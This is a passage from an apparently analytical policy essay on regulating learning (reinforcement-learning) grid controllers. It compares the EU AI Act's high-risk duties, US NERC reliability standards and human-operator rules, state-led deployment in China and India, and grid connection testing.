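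Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself and its surroundings, which the provider may achieve through backups and fail-safe plans. If the system continues to learn after release, the provider must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if the battery's bids regularly lower the evening price and the next version learns from those prices, it may learn to expect low evening prices and save its energy for another hour, whose price it then lowers as well. The article clearly covers a policy that learns in service, but it is less clear whether monthly retraining outside the live system counts as continuing to learn.

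These duties are binding, unlike Ofgem's guidance. Fines for breaking them can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller companies. The Act does not define "appropriate" robustness for a grid controller, so the provider has to propose a figure and defend it.

### Self-assessment and planned changes

The provider also decides whether it has met these duties. Under Article 43(2), providers of all Annex III systems except biometric ones follow a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system. Critical infrastructure systems are registered nationally instead of in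 the EU's main database. No outside body examines the policy beforehand, although authorities can demand the documents later.

The European Union confirmed in its July amendments that biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that currently involve notified bodies, the independent organisations that governments authorise to assess products. The same law lists technical specialisms for these bodies, including AI systems that "learn from their environment". So lawmakers regard reinforcement learning as a field that needs its own expertise, but they do not require those experts to have a role in electricity. The Commission can extend outside assessment to critical infrastructure without a new act of parliament. Self-assessment is quicker and cheaper, and the provider knows its controller's policy best, but the provider also has the most to lose from a negative finding.

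A provider must assess its system again if retraining amounts to a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) confirms that, for systems that continue to learn, changes planned in the initial assessment are not substantial modifications if the technical documentation describes them in advance.

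For the battery, a provider might write a plan like this:

- Each month it retrains the same neural network on the latest two years of prices and grid data, with the same reward and constraints.
- Each new version must pass 30,000 simulated faults and stay within stated limits on voltage and rate of change.
- If a version fails, the previous one stays in service.

Twelve versions a year could then run under one assessment. This answers much of the objection that certification would delay updates, at least for the kinds of updates the provider foresaw. If the owner added a frequency service or changed the reward, the provider would have to determine whether the change affected the controller's compliance or intended purpose, and would probably have to start a new assessment.

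The plan's value depends on its detail. An engineer can check the version above, whereas "monthly retraining to improve performance" would cover nearly any change. The Act requires a detailed description and an explanation of how the system will stay compliant, but no outsider has to approve the plan before the provider relies on it. Even if the system passes its tests every month, its behaviour may have changed in conditions between those tested, which was the original reason for treating learned software differently.

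The duties can also move to another company. The European Commission notes in its draft that an owner who makes a substantial modification to someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider. A battery owner that buys a policy and retrains it outside the supplier's plan could therefore take on all the duties described here.

### Reporting serious incidents

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occur. An incident is serious if the AI directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights law, or "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

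Providers must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure, and the first report may be incomplete. A disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is "irreversible". Operators usually restore power within hours or days, so it is unclear whether an ordinary blackout qualifies unless it also kills someone or damages property. Where other EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty on the provider, the Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

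The provider must also investigate the incident, but Article 73(6) bars it from altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes without first telling the authorities. A provider that retrains monthly would have to keep the policy that was running when the incident occurred, and one whose policy learns in service would need a saved copy of the policy as it was at that moment.

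The duty does not cover near misses. If the battery's policy gives a dangerous command and the safety layer blocks it, the provider should record and study the event, but other battery owners may never hear of it. The Act also does not decide who pays for damage. The Florence School of Regulation points out that EU product liability law does not cover some losses, such as damage to a network from malfunctioning AI, so a network company would have to rely on national law.

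### The delay and the missing standards

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty.

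The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. In October 2026 they published the first standard, which covers quality management at AI providers, while the others were still in development. Providers therefore have no standard yet for how robust a controller's policy must be or how people should oversee it. The Act also provides for national sandboxes, where companies can test systems under supervision, and governments now have until August 2027 to open them. Authorities must take a sandbox report into account when they assess compliance, so the report carries more legal weight than taking part in Ofgem's pilot.

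Systems in use before 2 December 2027 stay exempt until their design changes significantly, and new units of the same type and model share the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption rule is hard to apply to a controller that is retrained monthly. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, which depends on what the provider planned in its first assessment, but an exempt system never had that assessment. Its owner could argue that retraining doesn't change the design, while a regulator could argue that the exemption ended the first time retraining affected compliance.

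### Is the scope too narrow or too broad?

Critics who find the scope too narrow point to software that affects safety indirectly or collectively. The Florence School of Regulation reports that researchers and stakeholders worry about demand-side management, in which software shifts the consumption of homes and factories. Turning thousands of water heaters back on in the same minute could overload a local network, even though switching a single heater is harmless. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* warns that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could exempt critical systems such as AI-supported braking. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, concludes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken the Act as a whole.

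Defenders of the narrow scope can answer that grid codes and market rules still apply to everything the Act leaves out. Nearly all control-room software has some distant link to safety, and if all of it were classified as high-risk, the authorities would have less time for the few systems that could cause a blackout. The new definition also isn't narrower in every respect, since a dangerous failure brings an optimisation system back into scope.

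The German AI Association (2026), a trade body, wrote in March that the Act placed disproportionate burdens on start-ups and smaller companies, and cited a Commission estimate that the proposed changes would save up to €5 billion by 2029. It also objected to a proposed start date that depended on a later Commission decision, and the final law sets fixed dates instead. The costs of the high-risk duties look manageable for a grid controller, because the provider assesses its own compliance, smaller companies can use simplified documentation, and a planned retraining needs no new assessment. A company that can't afford the required logging and testing probably should not run a policy that controls 50 MW.

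For learning controllers, the narrow scope is the more serious problem. The duties suit a control policy that changes every month better than anything in British guidance does, but the critical entity condition and the emphasis on direct protection could exclude most of the batteries that might use such a policy. Small owners would fall outside the duties even if they all bought the same policy from the same supplier. A defect in one update could then affect hundreds of megawatts of batteries even though no system involved was classed as high-risk.

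## The United States: reliability standards and the human operator

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's AI Act. Its mandatory rules for the high-voltage grid, the reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), rely heavily on human operators. These operators must pass an exam, and the companies that employ them answer for breaches. NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in grid operations says that the operator "should have the final input".

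That settles who is in charge, provided there is time for a person to have any input at all.

### The case for keeping a person in charge

Operators know things that are missing from the software. A line crew may have phoned to say it is running late, or a transformer may have behaved oddly last week. Westerbeck and colleagues learned from operators' refusals about constraints that their software had lacked. A policy can use such facts only if someone has put them into its inputs, simulator or reward.

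People can also deal with events that hardly appear in any training data. In the early hours of 15 February 2021, power plants across Texas failed in extreme cold and the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. After nine minutes below that level, relays would have started to disconnect more generators. Operators ordered utilities to cut off customers in stages, and the frequency recovered after a little over four minutes. It never quite fell to 59.3 hertz, where automatic load cuts would have begun, so the operators prevented a collapse of the whole grid, although millions of customers lost power in freezing weather.

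Requiring a human operator also has a legal advantage, because regulators can examine a person before giving them authority and question them after an accident. Like Britain's technology-neutral rules, the requirement works without a legal definition of AI.

This approach currently places little burden on American operators because they mostly use AI for advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the Texas system operator, describes machine learning as decision support that gives operators recommendations in real time. Texas RE (2026), the regional body that monitors compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, likewise taught a sequence in a March talk in which the model makes a prediction from new data, an operator reviews it, and then someone decides. PJM, which runs the largest US electricity market, reported in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's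 Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". The Department of Energy is also funding tools that support operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026).

### What the standards certify

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves NERC's standards, and either body can then enforce them (FERC, 2026). Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

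One of the standards, PER-003, requires NERC-certified staff in the real-time control positions of companies that balance supply and demand, operate transmission or coordinate reliability across a region. Staff earn the certificate by exam and keep it through continuing education. Another standard requires power plants to follow a transmission operator's instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. NERC defines such an instruction as a command by operating personnel, which implies that a human gives it.

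No NERC standard approves control software as such. Three sets of rules come near it:

- TOP-010 requires transmission operators and balancing companies to have procedures for dealing with poor-quality real-time data and analysis, and to monitor whether their alarm software is working.
- CIP-010, a cybersecurity standard, makes companies control changes to their more important systems and check that a change has not weakened security. A retrained policy could pass that check and still control voltage worse than the previous one.
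- NERC certifies the organisations that run the grid, and its rules of procedure list major changes to the control room's main software among the reasons for a fresh review. The review asks whether the organisation can still do its job. Monthly retraining of one component would probably not trigger it.

Other standards cover protection misoperations and automatic schemes, and NERC has recently extended registration to many smaller inverter-based resources. Market conduct falls under FERC's separate rule against manipulation.

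If the battery with a single policy were in the United States, the weak point would be that the certified operator works for the transmission company. PER-003 does not apply to companies that only own or operate power plants. The certified operator could order the battery to change its output, but nobody with a NERC certificate would have to watch the policy, and the firm that trains it might not be registered with NERC. The transmission operator would then have the final say on what the battery should deliver, without seeing how the software produces its commands or knowing when the owner last replaced it.

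### Federal action on AI since the white paper

FERC and NERC have been working on AI since 2024, mainly because data centres use so much electricity. On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for "computational loads". *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) explains that these facilities can affect the grid because they are large and sensitive to changes in voltage and frequency. NERC's stakeholders had already published voluntary advice in May. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* says such loads can change so quickly that they limit operators' ability to respond in real time. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC had submitted a proposal to FERC by November.

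None of this governs AI that controls the grid, but it shows how binding rules for learning controllers could come about. FERC can order NERC to write a standard by a set deadline, a power that FERC (2026) restated in the July order. NERC responded to that order within about four months. A standard for learning controllers would need no new act of Congress if it stayed within FERC's authority over reliability.

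NERC has also considered AI as a security problem. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) presented a NERC review of whether its security standards can cope with emerging risks, including AI. A survey for the review ranked attacks on AI tools 18th out of 21 risks. "Regulatory lag" came 20th and unregistered third-party operators came last, although a contractor that runs battery policies could be one. The ranking deserves little weight because there were only 88 responses, 43 of them indicated fatigue with the number of risks, and the scores were close together. The survey item on AI also concerned attacks on AI tools, not mistakes that a policy makes unaided.

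The roadmap's recommendations cover areas like multi-factor authentication, encryption and cloud services, and none is specific to AI. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, told the American Public Power Association that the operating environment "is evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development". She was talking about security, but retraining controllers every month would make it even harder for standards to keep up.

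NERC's *RISC ERO Reliability Risk Priorities Report* (2025) also treats AI mainly as a source of demand in its chapter on the changing grid, but two of its other concerns matter more for human oversight. It describes a significant risk that the industry will not find enough skilled staff, partly because the work now combines engineering with information technology. It also finds that new equipment, such as plants that combine several resources under one controller, is outpacing the software operators use to manage the grid in real time. A policy of keeping people in charge depends on having enough skilled staff and giving them tools that show what the controllers are doing.

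The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers more direct advice on AI in control systems. It helped write a set of principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Wills summarises the principles for plant owners in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*. They begin with understanding AI and considering whether to use it at all, then cover human oversight and a safe fallback. Like Ofgem's, this is guidance, and an owner who ignores it does not violate any reliability standard.

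### NIST's planned profile

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards and measurement, is working on more detailed guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary method for finding and reducing risks throughout an AI system's life. In April 2026, Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out plans in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* for a version of the framework, or "profile", for critical infrastructure.

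The profile is to cover deterministic behaviour, explainability, resistance to attack, testing, and operation that fails safely or degrades gradually. It should also help infrastructure companies tell their suppliers what they need. That could be useful to a battery owner, who may not know what evidence to ask for when buying a control policy from a contractor.

Several of the concept note's examples would suit grid control:

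- systems that predict and maintain stability and come with performance guarantees that someone can verify
- plant monitoring that detects when conditions have moved outside the range in which the AI was verified
- optimisation software that degrades gradually when conditions turn bad and alerts its human supervisors
- autonomous machines with redundant safety systems and a deterministic controller to fall back on.

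These examples allow more autonomy than NERC's white paper does. Only one of the note's eight examples, on compliance monitoring, explicitly keeps a "human-in-the-loop". For machines that act on their own, NIST relies on guardrails and backup controllers.

Deterministic behaviour is only a partial safeguard. A frozen, deterministic policy can still respond badly to an untested fault, and each monthly retraining can change that response. The profile would be much more useful to grid companies if it stated how much testing to repeat after retraining. The concept note promises a "full lifecycle approach" but doesn't specify how much retesting that involves.

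It gives no date for a draft either. NIST's *Concept Note* page invites people to join a community of interest, with a mailing list and a planned Slack channel. In *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, encouraged its members to contribute. The National Academies held a workshop on related questions in Washington on 26 October, *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026), whose scope included AI agents as well as older machine learning. American institutions are still collecting views on good practice, and the profile will offer companies "practices to consider" without obliging them to adopt any.

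### State measures

NERC's standards apply to the high-voltage grid, while states regulate most local networks and the utilities that run them. Three states have approached AI quite differently.

Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York's audit of AI use by utilities identified a risk in "growing dependency". An audit can find software that a regulator did not know about, which is useful because some companies are unsure where they use AI. It does not by itself set requirements for what a controller must be able to do.

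California's Senate Bill 833, introduced in 2025, proposed the strictest form of human control. It would require state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor the AI in real time and approve each plan or action before the AI carried it out. That could work for a switching plan that takes effect in 20 minutes, but a voltage controller would be useless if it had to wait for approval. Because the bill focuses on state agencies, it would also leave out the private utilities that supply most Californians.

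Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computing resources. It also requires anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure to have a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework such as NIST's. NIST's voluntary profile could acquire some legal force this way. But the law requires deployers to write the policy only after they deploy the system, and it does not require anyone to approve the policy or test the controller.

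### How well people supervise reliable automation

A human check is useful only if the person would notice bad advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. On the few events the aid missed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it more often than not, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

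High reliability can make people worse at noticing an automatic system's failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers carry out two manual tasks while an automatic system monitored for engine faults. People whose system's reliability stayed constant noticed 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose system's reliability alternated between high and low. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very well. That result supports NERC's position, since a company could assign someone solely to watch the controller. However, control-room staff usually have several jobs at once, especially in an emergency.

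Certified operators have far more training than these volunteers, and a control room differs from a flight simulator, but experience does not seem to solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found over-reliance on automation among experts as well as novices. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working shortly after 2.14 p.m. Its operators did not know this, and for more than an hour they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy, even though neighbouring companies phoned about line trips that did not show on FirstEnergy's screens. The uncontrolled cascade started after 4 p.m., so the operators would have had time to act if they had doubted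 their software. The fault was a missing warning rather than bad advice from a learned policy, but the operators made the same mistake as the students did when their aid gave no alert.

A good learning controller would create similar conditions. Suppose it recommends an action every five minutes and one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous. An operator on a 12-hour shift would see 144 recommendations, and a dangerous one only about once every seven shifts, so the operator would soon get into the habit of approving them all.

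### Reaction times and the supervision of limits

Even an alert operator reacts too slowly to control much of the grid. People need about a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, and far longer to understand an alarm and choose a response. British nuclear regulators expect safety systems to work without human action for about 30 minutes. NERC's deadlines for operators are of similar length. Companies generally have 15 minutes to restore the balance after losing a large generator, and at most 30 minutes to correct a breach of the most critical operating limits.

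| Layer | Time available | What a person can realistically do |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Less than a tenth of a second | Choose settings beforehand and review events afterwards |
| Frequency and voltage | Seconds | Set targets and limits, or switch to another control mode |
| Dispatch and switching | Usually 5 to 30 minutes | Approve or reject single actions |
| Markets | Minutes to a day | Approve day-ahead bids and set limits on faster ones |

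Read literally, "final input" would rule out automation that American grids have used for decades. Automatic generation control sends new signals to power plants every few seconds. If it sent one every four seconds, an operator would have to approve 21,600 signals a day.

Defenders of human control can reply that operators have always supervised automatic generation control without approving each signal. They set its targets, watch its performance and suspend it when it performs badly. Voltage control at large power plants works similarly. The transmission operator sets a target voltage, an automatic regulator maintains it, and the plant's operator must report within 30 minutes if the regulator goes out of service or changes mode. On this view, a person should decide where a learning controller may act and when it must stop, but can leave individual actions to the controller.

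For the battery, an operator might let the policy change reactive power by up to 20 megavars a minute while the local voltage stays within 2% of its target, and have a fixed formula take over if the voltage leaves that band. The operator can set these limits carefully in advance and then watch a few quantities instead of judging thousands of commands, which also reduces the temptation to approve everything.

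Having operators set limits on the controller, with a fallback, is a much better account of human control than having them approve each action, and NERC could adopt it without giving up the principle that people are in charge. It requires proof that something faster than the operator will enforce the limits and that the fallback will work when needed. Operators also have to know the controller well enough to choose sensible limits, and retraining the controller erodes that knowledge. NERC's training standard, PER-005, gives companies six months to check that operators can perform a task that has changed. The battery's owner would replace the controller's policy about six times in that period, but the standard does not treat a new policy as a change to the operator's task.

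## China and India: deployment led by the state

The Chinese state owns the companies that run the country's grid. State Grid covers most of the country, and China Southern Power Grid covers five provinces in the south. The government can therefore introduce learning controllers by instructing them to do so, whereas regulators in Europe and the United States mostly write rules for companies that make their own decisions.

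### The case for state direction

A grid company that employs the dispatchers and is responsible for blackouts is well placed to judge a controller. It has the real network model and years of operating data, which an outside certifier would have to get from it. It is also the only possible buyer of main-grid software in its area, so a supplier can't sell a control policy it rejects to a less careful buyer there. Its own acceptance test can therefore serve as a certificate, without anyone first having to create a market in certificates.

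State ownership also makes faults easier to correct. State Grid can order all its provincial companies to restore the previous version of a defective control policy on the same day. If hundreds of small battery owners in Europe buy the same defective policy, each has to find out about the fault and act on it.

It can also stage a rollout, although a trial in one province finds only the more common faults. Suppose an update contains a defect that rare conditions trigger about once every ten years on a provincial grid. The chance that a two-year trial in one province reveals it is

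1 − e^(−2/10) ≈ 0.18.

If 25 provinces adopt the update, the defect will appear in one of them about every five months. A common owner can use the first failure to protect the other 24, as long as the province where it happened reports it candidly.

The state also has the money for this. State Grid plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026). Most of that will pay for ordinary grid equipment. Xinhua's *China intensifies digital push in energy sector amid AI boom* (2026) reports that the whole power sector invested more than 42 billion yuan directly in digitalisation in 2025.

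### Targets for AI and the treatment of dispatch

China's main planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), and the National Energy Administration, which regulates the sector, set the direction in September 2025. They did so in "implementation opinions", a type of document that tells local governments and state companies what to work towards. *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025) sets these targets for 2027:

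- deep use of at least five specialised large models in industries such as power grids, generation and coal
- at least ten demonstration projects that other companies can copy
- ways of applying AI in 100 typical situations, which the document calls scenarios
- 100 new or improved technical standards.

By 2030, China's AI technology for energy should be generally at a world-leading level.

The opinions set more cautious goals for the grid than for other industries. They call for autonomous decision-making and routine unmanned work in coal mines, and for "black screen" operation of pipelines, in which the system needs little or no human input in normal conditions. Power grid companies are to "explore" AI models in decision support and dispatch control. The listed dispatch applications include forecasting, security analysis, market clearing and the handling of extreme emergencies. The opinions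 allow AI more freedom in virtual power plants, which coordinate many small batteries and flexible loads as if they were one plant. There, AI may generate the control instructions itself, based on the dispatch centre's orders.

The NDRC and National Energy Administration recognise "black-box algorithms" as a problem and ask for research on explainability. They also propose exploring a security governance system, indicators for evaluating AI, and an industry platform for testing against standards. However, the opinions don't require a dispatcher to approve an AI system's actions or anyone to retest a retrained policy. Standards are to be based on experience with demonstration projects, so the first controllers will go into service before the standards for later ones are written.

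Four government bodies issued a second plan, the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026), dated 8 April and published in May. Much of it concerns electricity for data centres. Wang (2026), in the Chinese energy newspaper article *人工智能与能源加速“双向奔赴”*, reported that it also provides for a platform to test and verify AI in energy scenarios, and for continued work to standardise the conditions that AI must meet before companies use it in the sector. Entry conditions backed by a test platform could become a form of certification, but their value for a learning controller would depend on whether they covered rare faults and each later version of the controller's policy.

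Trials are meanwhile going ahead in China. A November 2025 call for pilot projects offered possible state funding and some influence on industry standards, according to Dialogue Earth's *China seeks scalable AI models to support power sector*. In May 2026 the government published a first list of 51 "high-value" scenarios, including grid dispatch, virtual power plants and storage management, according to chinapolicy's *the AI+ energy action plan*. Seetao's *Artificial intelligence energy field promotion will release multiple signals* (2026) reports that the head of the energy administration told centrally owned energy companies to take the lead in opening such scenarios to AI developers.

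The National Energy Administration's notice on the scenarios and pilots, *关于发布“人工智能+”能源高价值场景清单和组织开展试点申报工作的通知* (2026), sets the selection rules. An energy company partners with an AI supplier and writes a plan for the pilot. A provincial energy authority or the head office of a centrally owned energy group then recommends it, and each may recommend up to ten projects. Applicants need a clean record on quality and safety, and their applications must contain no state or commercial secrets. A reviewer would need detailed network data to judge a dispatch controller, but such data may well be secret.

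### How dispatch and security rules bind the software

Older, stricter rules fill part of the gap. The State Council's 1993 regulation on grid dispatch requires lower dispatch centres to obey higher ones, and dispatchers to be trained and certified before they go on duty. Nobody may operate equipment that a dispatch centre controls without permission from the dispatcher on duty, except in an emergency to protect people or equipment.

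This comes closer to requiring human control than anything in the AI policies. A dispatcher would not necessarily have to approve every action, because a dispatch centre could supervise a learning controller as it already supervises automatic generation control. The regulation establishes who has authority over the controller but includes no test of whether its learned policy is fit to be given control.

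The rules on control-system security affect the software's design more directly. The NDRC's current version, in force since January 2025, separates the systems that monitor and control the grid from office systems, puts them on a dedicated network, and requires one-way isolation devices at the boundary. Commands between control centres and plants also need authentication. These measures guard against attacks and false data, which Lyu Tingyan, a deputy general manager of China Three Gorges Corporation, told Xinhua could have severe consequences as machines take on more of the decisions.

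The battery controlled by a single policy would be awkward to build under these rules, because its bidding needs market prices and weather forecasts from outside the protected zone, while its voltage control belongs inside. If the owner retrained the policy on a commercial cloud service, the new version would have to enter the zone through an authorised route. Any learning while the battery is in service would have to happen on computers inside the zone.

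The boundary is therefore also a natural point for the company to examine each version. But security checks cover malicious code and unauthorised connections, so a file with neither could pass even if the policy it contains handles voltage badly. The zones also give little protection against a faulty sensor inside them, because its readings reach the policy by the proper route.

Equipment owners also face technical tests. *加快构建新型电力系统行动方案*, China's plan for a "new-type power system" from 2024 to 2027, calls for revised connection standards for renewables, vehicle charging and storage. It also calls for better tolerance of frequency and voltage disturbances and stronger connection testing, which would apply to a battery regardless of the software controlling it.

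### Jiangsu and other documented projects

The best-known Chinese learning controller began at GEIRI North America, a State Grid research institute in California. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) presented it as an autonomous dispatch and control system that could cope with the growing variability of grids. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an early test in which the controller adjusted the voltage settings of five generators on a simulated grid with 14 buses. It started with no knowledge of voltage control. In the eighth training episode, it needed two actions to clear the voltage violations. By the 5,000th, it cleared violations at six buses with one action.

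The institute's work then led to the prototype in the Jiangsu control centre. According to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, the prototype's task was to keep voltages within limits and reduce transmission losses without overheating any line. It calculated each action almost instantly, which left nearly all of the five minutes between data updates for a dispatcher to review the action or a simulator to test it. The controller's speed was therefore no reason to remove the dispatcher from this task. Xinhua reports that Guo Jianbo of the Chinese Academy of Engineering has proposed a similar simulated test, in which digital twins are used to verify strategies that AI generates.

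The published summary of the Jiangsu work omits how long the policy was in service, how many of its actions dispatchers accepted or refused, and which body, if any, approved it. Those details matter because the periodic online training could change the policy after it entered the control centre. The developers' project page, *Grid Mind*, describes the control strategies both as autonomous and as support for grid operators.

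Di Shi, who presented Grid Mind in 2019, later worked on the New England study. In 2024, Shi and colleagues wrote that the real-world use of such controllers in power system operations "remains underexplored" and that there was a marked shortage of empirical research on it. One of Grid Mind's developers would probably not have written this if the work in Jiangsu had led to a long period of well-documented unattended operation.

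In neighbouring Zhejiang, State Grid staff helped to develop RL for planning, a safer task because engineers have time to find mistakes in a plan before it reaches the grid. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained agents to adjust grid controllers so that line flows stayed within limits, both in normal conditions and after equipment failures. They wanted to spare engineers the many simulations needed to plan future operating scenarios.

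More recent projects in operation use other kinds of AI, or do not clearly use RL. *人工智能与能源双向赋能 全链条重塑能源发展格局* (Zhu, 2026) describes a virtual power plant in Suzhou that directly controls air conditioning, storage and vehicle charging, and can cut demand by 30 MW within five minutes. The head of the energy administration told reporters that a large model called Yudian helps to draft dispatch plans for the main grid. Dong Peng, an expert at an energy conservation association, predicted that provincial grids would later have systems that produce hundreds of plans within minutes and label each with its level of risk. But Dong also said that AI could not yet take sole charge of a large grid's security, and that it would be best to combine people and machines. This fits the cautious wording of the 2025 opinions, and suggests that China is ahead in organising trials rather than in handing control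 to AI.

### Who judges the results

The main objection to the Chinese approach is that the organisation deploying a controller also judges its safety and has little reason to publish its failures. State Grid sponsored the research behind Grid Mind, one of its institutes developed the controller, and one of its subsidiaries ran the prototype. In the 2026 pilots, the head office of a state energy group can recommend its own subsidiaries' projects. The energy administration makes the final selection, but it also has rollout targets to meet. An engineer at one of these companies who thinks a controller's policy is unsafe would have to tell superiors whose success depends partly on deploying it. Outsiders mostly see the results the developers choose to publish.

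Defenders of letting a state grid company judge itself can argue that it has a powerful incentive to be careful, since a large blackout would damage its leaders' careers as well as its finances. The government also investigates power accidents under a 2011 State Council regulation, which assigns more severe accidents to higher levels of government. Other jurisdictions also rely on companies' own judgement. The EU lets providers of high-risk grid software assess themselves, and Britain leaves the remaining risk of a "black box" to the company that uses it.

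This is a good answer for large blackouts, which nobody can hide. It is less convincing for small failures and near misses, which would reveal a bad policy early. Under the same 2011 regulation, the regulator may let a company investigate an ordinary accident itself if no customer lost power. State Grid can still share the lessons internally and fix its own controllers without telling the public. But outsiders then have less evidence for judging the technology. They include foreign buyers, because the 2025 opinions encourage companies to take Chinese AI products and standards abroad. Much of the objection would disappear if someone independent of the applicants ran the planned test platform and published failures as well as passes.

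### India's divided control

Government-owned companies also own most of India's grid, but they answer to different governments. Grid-India, a central government company, runs the national control centre and five regional ones, while each state has its own. In July 2012, two blackouts on successive days affected about 620 million people at their peak. The official inquiry found, among other causes, that state control centres had not responded adequately when regional centres told them to reduce excess demand. If an Indian ministry discovered a defective policy, it would have to persuade or direct many separate bodies to withdraw it, so India could not count on the quick correction that makes China's approach attractive.

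In India, general electricity rules would apply to a learning controller. The Electricity Act of 2003 requires generators and network companies to follow the control centres' directions. The Central Electricity Authority sets technical standards for connection, and the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission's 2023 grid code governs operation. These duties apply to a plant's owner whether or not the plant's software learns, much as similar duties do in Britain and Australia. India's national AI guidelines of November 2025 favoured using existing law over passing a new AI statute.

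India's 2023 grid code requires owners to repeat performance tests on generating equipment every five years or after major retrofitting. This provides a regular check after connection, but five years is a long interval for learned software. An owner who retrained a solar plant's controller every month would install about 60 control policies between scheduled tests. "Retrofitting" normally means changing equipment, so installing a new neural network on the same hardware would probably not trigger an earlier test.

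## What a grid connection test certifies, and when a change requires a new one

Regulators in countries such as Britain and India rely on grid codes to keep out plants that handle frequency or voltage badly. It is much less clear how much a plant's approval shows about its behaviour once the owner has replaced the control policy used in the tests.

### What the tests measure

The EU's current connection code for generators, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/631* (2016), sorts plants into four types, from A (0.8 kW and up) to D, and gives the larger ones more duties. In continental Europe, a plant becomes type C at 50 MW and type D at 75 MW, unless the country sets lower thresholds. Any plant that connects at 110 kV or more is also type D. In a country that uses the 50 MW threshold, a 49.9 MW solar farm on a lower-voltage line has to pass one response test, for high frequency, while a 50 MW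 solar farm has to pass up to eight more.

Several of these tests concern droop, which describes how strongly a plant reacts to a change in frequency. It is the percentage change in frequency divided by the percentage change in output that follows:

droop = (Δf / 50 Hz) / (ΔP / maximum capacity)

For a 50 MW unit with 5% droop, a frequency change of 0.2 Hz therefore gives

ΔP = (0.2 / 50) × 50 MW / 0.05 = 4 MW.

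The calculation starts at the edge of the deadband, a narrow range around 50 Hz in which the controller is set not to respond. With a 0.05 Hz deadband, the unit adds 4 MW when frequency falls to 49.75 Hz. System operators can choose a droop between 2% and 12%. In normal operation they can require a response of up to 10% of capacity, which this unit would reach 0.25 Hz beyond its deadband.

Nobody can shift the frequency of a continental grid for the sake of a test, so the tester feeds the plant's controller a false frequency signal. The main tests for a type C inverter-based plant are these:

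| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normal frequency response | Injects steps and ramps that call up the whole response range | Full response within the operator's time limit (normally 30 seconds at most) and no undamped oscillations |
| Large frequency drop | Injects a drop that calls for at least 10% of capacity, starting from 80% output or less | Output follows the specified droop, without undamped oscillations |
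| Reactive power range | Runs the plant at maximum reactive power at three output levels, for 30, 30 and 60 minutes, both supplying and absorbing | The plant keeps going and no protection operates |
| Voltage control | Applies a step change in voltage | 90% of the reactive power change arrives within a limit of 1 to 5 seconds, and the output settles within 5 to 60 seconds |

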